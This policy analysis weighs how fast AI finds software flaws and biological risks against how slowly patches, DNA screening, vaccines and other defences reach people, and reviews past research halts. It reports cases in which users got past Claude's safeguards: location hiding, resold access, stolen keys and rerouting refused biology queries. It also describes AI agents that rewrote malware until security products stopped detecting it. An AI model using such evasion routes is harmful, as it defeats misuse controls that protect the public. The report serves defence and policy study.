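A patch protects a machine only once its users install it. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a patch, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. Residual risk depends on what share of the world's vulnerable machines is now safe, which no figure for Glasswing shows.

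The nearest measurement comes from Moody's, the credit-rating company, which found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Organisations have strong reason to patch these flaws quickly, so less urgent patches may well take longer.

Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 87 days, a little over three months in total. For a single flaw that somebody deals with promptly, the defence time (D) is therefore well short of the seven-month head start (L). But half the cases take longer than the median, and most of the reported flaws were still waiting for a patch when the head start ended.

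| Step | How long it takes | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Thousands in a few weeks | Very little |
| Checking and reporting it | Six outside firms have reviewed a sixth of the candidates | Skilled reviewers |
| Writing a patch | About two weeks once somebody works on it | Volunteers' time |
| Installing it | A median of 87 days for flaws already under attack | Testing, shutdowns, neglect |

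This last step is easiest for browsers, which update themselves, and much harder for hospitals. A scanner or an infusion pump may contain a computer that only the manufacturer can change, and the hospital has to take the equipment out of use while somebody updates and tests it. A factory may run the same controllers for decades and stop the production line only a few times a year. Its engineers can reasonably fear a faulty patch more than an attack that may never come. These organisations also tend to be short of security staff. Lohn notes that there is so much critical infrastructure, of so many kinds, that it is difficult to defend all of it well, and that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams or the most talented people.

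Abandoned software gets no new patches, even if its owner would install them, because the company that made it has closed or the volunteer who maintained it has moved on. The owner has to replace the software, disconnect it or put some other barrier in front of it. Better models could help if they can write working patches without the original programmers, but somebody still has to take responsibility for installing them on important machines.

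### RSA keys that people should have replaced

People sometimes fail to adopt a defence that has existed for years. RSA is a method for encrypting messages and signing documents. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. For an old 1024-bit key, that number has about 309 digits.

In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number. A 1024-bit number is about 200 times as hard to factor, according to the usual formula for the best method, so a government or a very large company could probably break a key of that size if it were worth the money.

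A 2048-bit number is roughly a billion times harder to factor than a 1024-bit one. Software has supported 2048-bit keys for decades, and the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop making signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013.

The owners of the remaining 1024-bit keys therefore had nearly 13 years' warning and a finished defence, but no reason to spend money on a system that still worked. Replacing a key often means changing every device that relies on it, and some devices may be unable to handle a longer key. New keys also don't protect old messages, because an attacker who recorded traffic years ago can still read it after breaking the old key.

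If AI makes these keys easier to break, a halt in its development would delay that. But there is little reason to expect the owners to use a few more months when they did not use the past 13 years. A deadline with a penalty would be more useful. Cyber defences that depend on replacing things rather than patching them need such pressure as well as time.

### Attacks that investigators caught

Attackers were already using AI routinely before Mythos. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67% of these accounts had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware.

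Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes the most notable attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic found no cyberattack that used Fable or Mythos. The cases include:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until it passed.
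- Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, they went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A group in China that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for unknown flaws in network equipment. It produced more than a dozen possible ones in a single month.
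- One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14, with the AI running on access keys stolen from paying customers.

The last two cases weaken the argument that withholding Mythos kept this kind of ability from attackers. Students with a weaker model could already look for unknown flaws around the clock. The stolen keys are a problem for user checks, because the developer sees an approved customer when someone else is using the key.

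Criminals also tried to end the head start by getting hold of an unreleased Claude model. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI company's testing system and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched machines, as before, but one person could now run many attacks at once. This account of uplift is plausible, but Anthropic did not compare these attackers with similar ones who had no AI. It also chose the most striking cases, and can see only what happens on its own service. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step.

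Nobody can ban the user of an open-weight model. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article on the site of the investment firm a16z, describes an attack that used such a model, based on findings by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred agents running the model to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws made public four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

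This attack needed a cheap model and victims who hadn't installed a patch within four days. Most schools take longer than that. The agents also did not follow the attacker's instruction to leave 28 countries alone, so the attacker did not fully control the damage.

The growth in total harm is hard to estimate. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, say that misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks, have risen steeply, and call for shared reporting of serious ones. Government incident counts would be a better guide than one company's case studies, but only if they recorded whether the attacker had used AI, which victims often can't tell. The counts should also separate misuse from cases like the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, where the fault lay in a model's behaviour.

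### Less time after a flaw becomes public

Attackers now often start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026. Organisations typically take 87 days to patch flaws under attack, which implies that many machines remain vulnerable for around 11 weeks after attacks begin. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different companies that studied different sets of flaws.

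A quarterly figure doesn't show how much of the speed is due to AI, since attackers were often quick before AI. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group did look for a change in disclosure and exploitation statistics, and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

AI may also be undermining the practice of keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who had only a rough idea of an unpublished flaw, but whose agents found a way to exploit it before the public patch came out. Ezra and Zhang describe a similar case from October, when two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, leaked early. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix was available.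 In such a case, even a company that installs every patch within an hour is too late and has to rely on other protections, such as limiting what an intruder can reach.

At least a few people outside Anthropic know about each of Glasswing's 4,458 reported but unfixed flaws, and a careless remark by one of them might now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. Every patch also gives attackers a hint, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

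### Who gains in the end

Optimists expect, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, that defenders will win once they have worked through the backlog, because a program's maker can search the code for flaws before anyone else has it. Several Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check software before release, and Anthropic suggests rebuilding old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. Lohn adds that defenders benefit because attackers have to get past every layer of protection.

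Attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found so far. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used two of them.

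But these numbers are poor evidence about attackers. Defenders found most of these flaws and reported them privately, so the numbers show that flaws reported this way seldom leak. If a criminal finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, nobody credits AI with the discovery. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to start from successful attacks and work out how the attacker found the way in.

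The pessimists' case is mainly about money. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that for over a decade the shortage of skilled attackers protected most organisations. Suppose an attack on a small clinic would earn a criminal $2,000 and works one time in 20. It would earn $100 on average, too little for a skilled person to spend a week on. AISI estimates that an open-weight model's attempt on a practice network costs $46. At that cost, the same attack would be profitable, even though it would nearly always fail and the clinic might be no easier to break into than before.

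Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need AI agents trained to attack, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They would keep these agents inside audited practice networks and use the results to train agents that can only defend. This is an argument for restricting a dangerous model's release while continuing to develop it, though it requires someone to build and guard the tool that attackers would most like to steal.

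Optimists and pessimists are often talking about different defenders. The events of 2026 support the optimists about Mozilla, Microsoft and the big banks, which have staff, own their code and can send out updates, but they support the pessimists about schools, clinics and volunteer projects. This difference is a good reason to share Lohn's doubts about any single verdict.

Nobody yet knows whether defenders are reducing the number of flaws left to find. Anthropic's total rose by almost 12,000 between September and November, but the company was also scanning more projects. Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November model was better at finding flaws than its predecessor. A more informative test, which Mozilla could run on Firefox, would be to scan the same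 program with each new model after repairing everything the previous one found. If the optimists are right, the number of new serious flaws should fall towards zero.

VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked about 1,670 of its findings in the ledger as duplicates by November, up from two in September. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. But VulnCheck suspects that other defenders are independently finding the same flaws. If so, attackers with a similar model could find them too, which would make the unfixed flaws more dangerous and each completed repair more valuable.

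No cyber catastrophe occurred between April and November, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence that the preparation worked, because attackers have had an equally capable, unprotected model only since November. The organisations slowest to patch are the most exposed to that model, and delaying the release of American models further would no longer protect them from it.

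## How ready biological defences are

Project Glasswing found software flaws much faster than people could repair them, and biological defenders face a harder version of this problem. Finding a defence may take very little time, but making and testing it and getting it to everyone who needs it can take years.

### Five cases from Anthropic

In all five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, scientists hid their countries and used Claude for work that could support a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they meant harm.

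- A platform that resold access to AI models served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute.
- One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models left this person with two of Anthropic's weakest, which mainly gave clerical help.
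- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system.
- A researcher with state support catalogued animal venoms and built software to design new toxins, with painkillers as the stated aim.
- Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

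The filters let the last three through. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts doing work that could also lead to medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom.

People who read the same five cases came to very different conclusions. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who saw them before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), thinks nobody can tell from the cases whether a weapons programme was involved. The pathogens already make people ill in various parts of the world,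 and armies have ordinary reasons to study diseases that threaten their soldiers. Scientists might also hide their location just to get the best tools for their careers. David Stiefel thinks the risks in the cases are manageable and warns against both dismissing them and overreacting (NTI, *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*).

Koblentz's reading seems the most careful. He would want to see each researcher's publications, funding and institution before judging, and Anthropic has withheld those details, so outsiders can't check Weber's interpretation. Anthropic itself treats the cases as evidence of how routinely state-linked scientists evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". A 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

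The evidence about safeguards is stronger. After Anthropic banned the first platform, its operator returned within days and changed the software to send refused questions to other companies' models, which Anthropic's filters could not prevent. The users were working scientists with laboratories and grants, so the cases do not show what a lone beginner could do.

### What an attacker would meet next

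An attacker would meet five kinds of defence outside the AI model, in roughly the order below. Defences that work without advance knowledge of the pathogen are especially valuable against a designed virus.

| Defence | What it does | Must defenders know the pathogen first? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Stops an attacker from buying the genetic material | Mostly, because the software looks for listed sequences |
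| Laboratory controls | Keep samples and equipment from the wrong people | For lists of dangerous samples, but not for staff checks |
| Sequencing of sewage and patients' samples | Reveals an outbreak early | No, if the laboratory reads everything in the sample |
| Respirators and clean air | Stop people from breathing the pathogen in | No |
| Vaccines and drugs | Prevent or treat the illness | Nearly always |

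### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus without a natural sample usually has to order its DNA from a company, which can check the customer as well as the sequence. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, ranks this as more promising than over 200 other points where defenders could intervene. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The first synthetic poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

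By one common estimate, members of the industry's voluntary screening group make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. But an attacker can order from any of roughly 200 gene suppliers, including small ones that never joined. When MIT researchers tried to buy pieces of the 1918 influenza virus using simple disguises, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. IFP acknowledges heated debate about the methods of such published research, but says several unpublished tests also found screening inadequate. Sentinel Bio staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked why they wanted it.

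Their goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of suppliers screen, and that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose an attacker picks a supplier at random, four in five suppliers screen, and screening catches nine dangerous orders in ten. The order then gets through with probability

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28.

If every blocked attacker gives up or gets arrested, screening prevents nearly three quarters of purchases. That is close to the fourfold reduction in the invented biological case, although that case allowed only a year. If only half of the blocked attackers stop and the rest try elsewhere, about 44% eventually succeed. If they can all keep trying, they all eventually succeed. Screening therefore depends on suppliers reporting suspicious orders and police acting on the reports. It also helps if attackers don't know which suppliers screen. In Sentinel Bio's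 own, more detailed model, screening has little benefit until somewhat over half of suppliers take part.

AI makes the sequence check harder, because design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles the listed one. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes* summarises a Microsoft-led test that produced more than 76,000 rewritten versions of 72 dangerous proteins. After software makers patched their screening tools, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the other 3% would have been harmful. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls it an open question whether screening can keep up with better design tools.

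Checking customers has always been the weaker half of DNA synthesis screening. Edward You, who worked on the first US guidance as an FBI agent, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drafters put much less work into assessing customers' intentions than into listing dangerous sequences. A researcher at a state institute, like some of the users Anthropic banned, could easily pass an identity check.

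On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening compulsory for part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people with federal life-science funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

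The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the executive order that called for it. Even then, it won't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes further concerns from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that attackers could get around the length limit by using shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only newly sold machines and only the United States, and that people can also alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part.

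Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign gene suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, and IFP knows of a German company that did. However, a third of gene suppliers are in China, compared with a quarter in the United States.

Cost is a weak reason not to screen DNA orders. Free software can check sequences, and IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, while a gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined American DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to Congress. Bills to require screening across the whole US market were still pending in November.

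Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026), who support screening, write in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own because methods of assembling short pieces of DNA have improved. They still expect screening to be very useful, but would move their funding elsewhere if that changed.

### Controls on laboratories

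An attacker with a live sample may not need much synthetic DNA, since altering an existing virus is far easier than building one. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual controls on laboratories and their suppliers, including vetting staff, checking people who buy sensitive materials, restricting exports, and auditing automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

These controls work best against outsiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who was authorised to handle the bacteria. The controls also do little to stop a government that wants a weapon, because the government runs the laboratory and vets the staff.

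Much US oversight of risky research, including the screening policy, depends on federal funding. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard Belfer Center report by Sherwood Randall, proposes that every laboratory, including automated ones, follow safety rules that become stricter as the work gets riskier. The direct cost is mostly staff time and inspections. Passing such a law and training the inspectors would probably take years, longer than the head starts measured so far.

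### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients arrive with the same odd symptoms. Laboratories can find it sooner by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or swabs. A targeted test finds only the viruses it was designed to detect, while metagenomic sequencing reads everything in the sample and can pick up a virus that nobody has seen before. It costs more, though, because most of what it reads is harmless.

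The US wastewater network, which started in 2020, has at times covered more than a third of the population, mostly with targeted tests. Sherwood Randall wants Congress to set legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection, expand metagenomic sequencing, and create a trust fund to keep the work going between epidemics. She also wants better tools for telling engineered pathogens from natural ones, so that a state cannot count on attacking anonymously.

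As a rough calculation, suppose each infected person infects three others five days later. Starting from one person, the latest round of infections would reach 5,000 people after about 39 days. If one detection network raises the alarm at that point, a network ten times as sensitive would raise it at 500 people, about ten days sooner. Health workers would then have a tenth as many people to trace and isolate, which could decide whether they contain the outbreak.

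A warning helps only if people act on it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. Sequencing would help most against a disease that spreads for a long time before it makes people ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981.

### Respirators and clean air

Once a pathogen is spreading through the air, people can avoid breathing it in by wearing respirators. An N95, the standard disposable respirator in American hospitals, filters out at least 95% of test particles if it seals to the face. Reusable rubber respirators usually seal better and have replaceable filters.

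In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million, still only about two per American, and the government then began giving 400 million of them away. Sherwood Randall recommends investing in the capacity to supply protective equipment quickly, because a stockpile of disposable masks can run out in weeks.

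Cleaner indoor air protects people who have no mask or won't wear one. Fans can bring in outdoor air, filters can trap particles, and ultraviolet lamps can disable microbes. Engineers express the combined effect as equivalent air changes per hour. If a sick person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the number of air changes. Going from two per hour to twelve, the US standard for new hospital isolation rooms, cuts the amount of virus everyone else inhales to a sixth. Cleaner air helps much less when two people talk face to face.

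The equipment for cleaning indoor air is simple, but the United States alone has nearly 6 million commercial buildings and more than 140 million homes. Portable filters could reach many of them within months if manufacturers had enough to sell, while changing ventilation systems takes years.

### Vaccines and treatments

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public. A volunteer received the first dose in March 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. By then the official death toll was nearly 1.5 million. The rollout was the fastest in history, but IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

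In 2021 CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, proposed getting from a new pathogen to a first authorised vaccine in 100 days, and the G7 governments backed the goal. The COVID-19 vaccines took more than three times as long, even though they built on years of research on related coronaviruses. The goal also excludes the time needed to vaccinate most people.

At the same rate of spread as before, 100 days is 20 rounds of infection, and tripling 20 times is an increase of about 3.5 billion times. A real epidemic would slow long before that, as people stayed at home and the virus ran out of people to infect. But even a vaccine that met the 100-day goal would arrive far too late unless something else had slowed the outbreak.

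Governments can do some of the work in advance. Sherwood Randall favours prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, reserved factory capacity, and permanent contracts that let hospitals start clinical trials at once. Britain's RECOVERY trial shows the value of starting quickly. Within three months of enrolling its first patient in March 2020, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Prototype vaccines would help less against a virus designed to evade them.

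### Why a body is harder to patch than a program

Vaccine makers took two days to design a vaccine, nearly 11 months to test it and get it authorised, and more than two years to get it to the poorest countries. Better AI mainly shortens the design stage, which was already the quickest.

Vaccines take longer to test and deploy than software patches. A software company can test a patch on thousands of copies of a program overnight and withdraw it if something breaks. Vaccine researchers have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for enough people to be exposed to the virus, and nobody can remove a vaccine after injecting it. Each person also has to agree to be vaccinated, and somebody has to deliver each dose. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the world did not eradicate the disease until 1980.

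Biological repairs are also limited, because doctors can't redesign the human lung the way Mozilla can rewrite any line of Firefox. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) concludes that since "our bodies will never be fortresses", society must also stop people from making the worst pathogens at all. It also says society should ask what AI will be able to do when defences are ready, rather than what it can do today, which means comparing the defence time, D, with the head start, L. The paper adds that experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In one survey, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, about five years later than it did.

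Not all the differences favour the attacker, who still has to turn a design into a working virus in a laboratory. Kaelber, who engineers viruses for medicine, thinks AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot yet invent new ones from scratch. In his view, most of the defence against AI-assisted attacks is the same as the defence against natural pandemics of known viruses. He also thinks slowing the most advanced general models would achieve less in biology than in cybersecurity, because biologists rely on specialised design tools.

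The case for treating general models as a side issue may not hold for long. In November 2026, a month after Kaelber wrote, OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed without any specialised biology model. A protein is much simpler than a virus, but the result weakens that case.

### The case for building general defences now

Critics of a halt can accept the points above about vaccines and still object that vaccines are the wrong standard. Respirators and air filters work against unknown airborne viruses and need no clinical trials, and a government can order them today. On this view, a government worried about AI and pandemics should buy them instead of asking AI companies to halt.

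Reusable respirators cost roughly $30 each, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, a small sum compared with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the world economy. If nurses, farm workers and power engineers can work safely, everyone else can stay at home for a while without running out of food or electricity.

The clean-air example can be taken a little further. Suppose 80% of infections happen through shared indoor air, and upgrading a building to twelve air changes cuts those infections to a sixth. If a share x of indoor exposure takes place in upgraded buildings, including homes, each infected person infects

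3 − 2x

others instead of three. The table starts with one infected person and ignores the limit on how many people a virus can infect.

| Share of indoor exposure in upgraded buildings | People each case infects | New infections in the round at day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 2 | 1 million |
| 90% | 1.2 | 38 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, upgrading half the buildings does not stop the outbreak, but it leaves much more time for a vaccine. The upgrades would still not be enough by themselves, because a million infections on day 100 would become 64 million a month later, when most people would still be waiting for their first dose.

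This is a strong argument for spending the money, whatever anyone thinks about AI. It is an argument against a halt only if governments buy the equipment, which was available well before 2026. If a government has signed the contracts but needs another year for delivery, delaying the release of a dangerous biological model could still protect many people.

General defences also leave gaps. Masks and filters do nothing about a pathogen in food or water, or about mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) spreading through soil. They also would not stop chikungunya, the virus in the first of Anthropic's five cases, because people catch it from mosquitoes.

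## Past halts and what they show

Scientists, governments and AI companies have all halted dangerous work before. Some of these halts gave people time to prepare a defence. The scientists behind the latest halt in biology judged that no adequate defence was possible, and want the halt to last unless new evidence changes their minds.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and to put off joining DNA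 from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The delay was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading.

Nobody could enforce the request, but by most accounts everyone complied. Few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public grants, and the people asking were giving up their own experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had a suitable strain ready in 1976, the year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

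The halt delayed most experiments by about seven months. Some work on tumour viruses had to wait until NIH relaxed its rules in 1979. The defences took little time to put in place because the precautions only had to reach a small number of laboratories. No disaster followed, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared, so nobody can tell whether the halt prevented anything.

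### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often to find out how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or that someone might copy the method. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this work for a year from January 2012. In 2014 a US government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals.

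The government could enforce the pause by withholding money, but private and foreign laboratories were free to continue. Deciding which experiments the pause covered was also hard, because officials had to predict what an altered virus would do. NIH first stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempted scientists were adapting MERS to infect mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs. In the earlier algebra, the pause began with a high c, because it delayed defensive work as well as dangerous work.

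During the pause, a consultancy wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and a federal advisory board debated it. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Officials had used the time to write rules, but the public was hardly better protected against an escaped virus than before. The rules did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

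### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because every molecule would have to be reversed at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

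In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror organisms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them had at first doubted the danger. Some had wanted to build such organisms themselves. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included recipients of a 2019 US government grant of $3 million to design and construct mirror cells.

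They fear that immune systems would fail to control the bacteria. To raise antibodies, the body cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces to immune cells, but mirror proteins have resisted this cutting in experiments. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them away, whereas mirror bacteria might multiply. Mirror bacteria would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so the same strain might kill people, animals and plants.

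Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. A lack of food would probably not stop them either, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions could too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would become an invasive species, spreading through many ecosystems and infecting a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

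#### Why countermeasures would not be enough

Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria would very probably keep spreading even if scientists developed mirror antibiotics, resistant crops, and mirror viruses that attack the bacteria. These measures might save a hospital patient or a wheat farm, but nobody could treat every forest, river and wild animal, and the bacteria would keep evolving wherever they went untreated.

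In the formula for residual risk, the unprotected share would stay close to one for most living things, however long people had to prepare. This is the closest real example of Bostrom's case in which the defence time is infinite.

The solution from Asilomar doesn't work either. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on several nutrients that exist only in the laboratory. Evolution or human error might still defeat these safeguards, and even if they held, anyone with the organism could engineer them away. Two of the 38 scientists, writing in Think Global Health, estimate that this would take only moderate training in molecular biology. A malicious person who obtained even the safest-looking mirror bacterium would therefore have most of what they needed.

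#### What would stop and what would continue

The scientists drew the line some distance before the organism itself.

| Recommendation | Work |
|---|---|
| Stop | Research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium; making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell |
| Consider monitoring | Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA |
| Allow | Mirror molecules for medicine and research; most work on synthetic cells |

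The main benefit lost to the halt is a possible way of manufacturing mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make such molecules by other means, so Adamala and colleagues thought the benefits too small to justify the risk. This made their case for stopping much easier to make than a case against an AI model that also repairs software.

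Adamala and colleagues would reconsider the ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers could look for some of that evidence without building the organism, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to single mirror proteins. They could also develop ways to detect mirror life in case somebody breaks the ban. The group wants any work on countermeasures to happen openly and internationally, so that no country suspects another of preparing a weapon.

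#### How scientists and governments have responded

All known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped by the first half of 2025, according to an article in Think Global Health. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. The US National Academies began an independent scientific inquiry, and organisers planned further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

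Binding rules have been slower to come. The two writers say that scientific self-restraint is not enough, but that nobody has yet worked out which building blocks to restrict or how to enforce a limit. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that prevention was proving harder than people might expect, despite broad agreement among experts. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists as still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November, the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), an introduction for officials who may be new to the idea.

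A mirror ribosome would be a particularly hard case. Ribosomes are the machines cells use to make proteins. A mirror one could produce drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Ordinary synthetic-cell research poses a similar problem, because if biologists learn to assemble a normal bacterium from non-living parts, someone with mirror versions of those parts could follow the same steps.

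The halt has lasted so far, but nobody has yet been able to break it. Glickstein estimates that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years. Chemists can make mirror DNA thousands of letters long, but the smallest genome that keeps a laboratory bacterium alive has about 530,000 letters. This leaves time to write laws before anyone has a product to sell or a lead to protect, time that AI companies and their regulators have rarely had.

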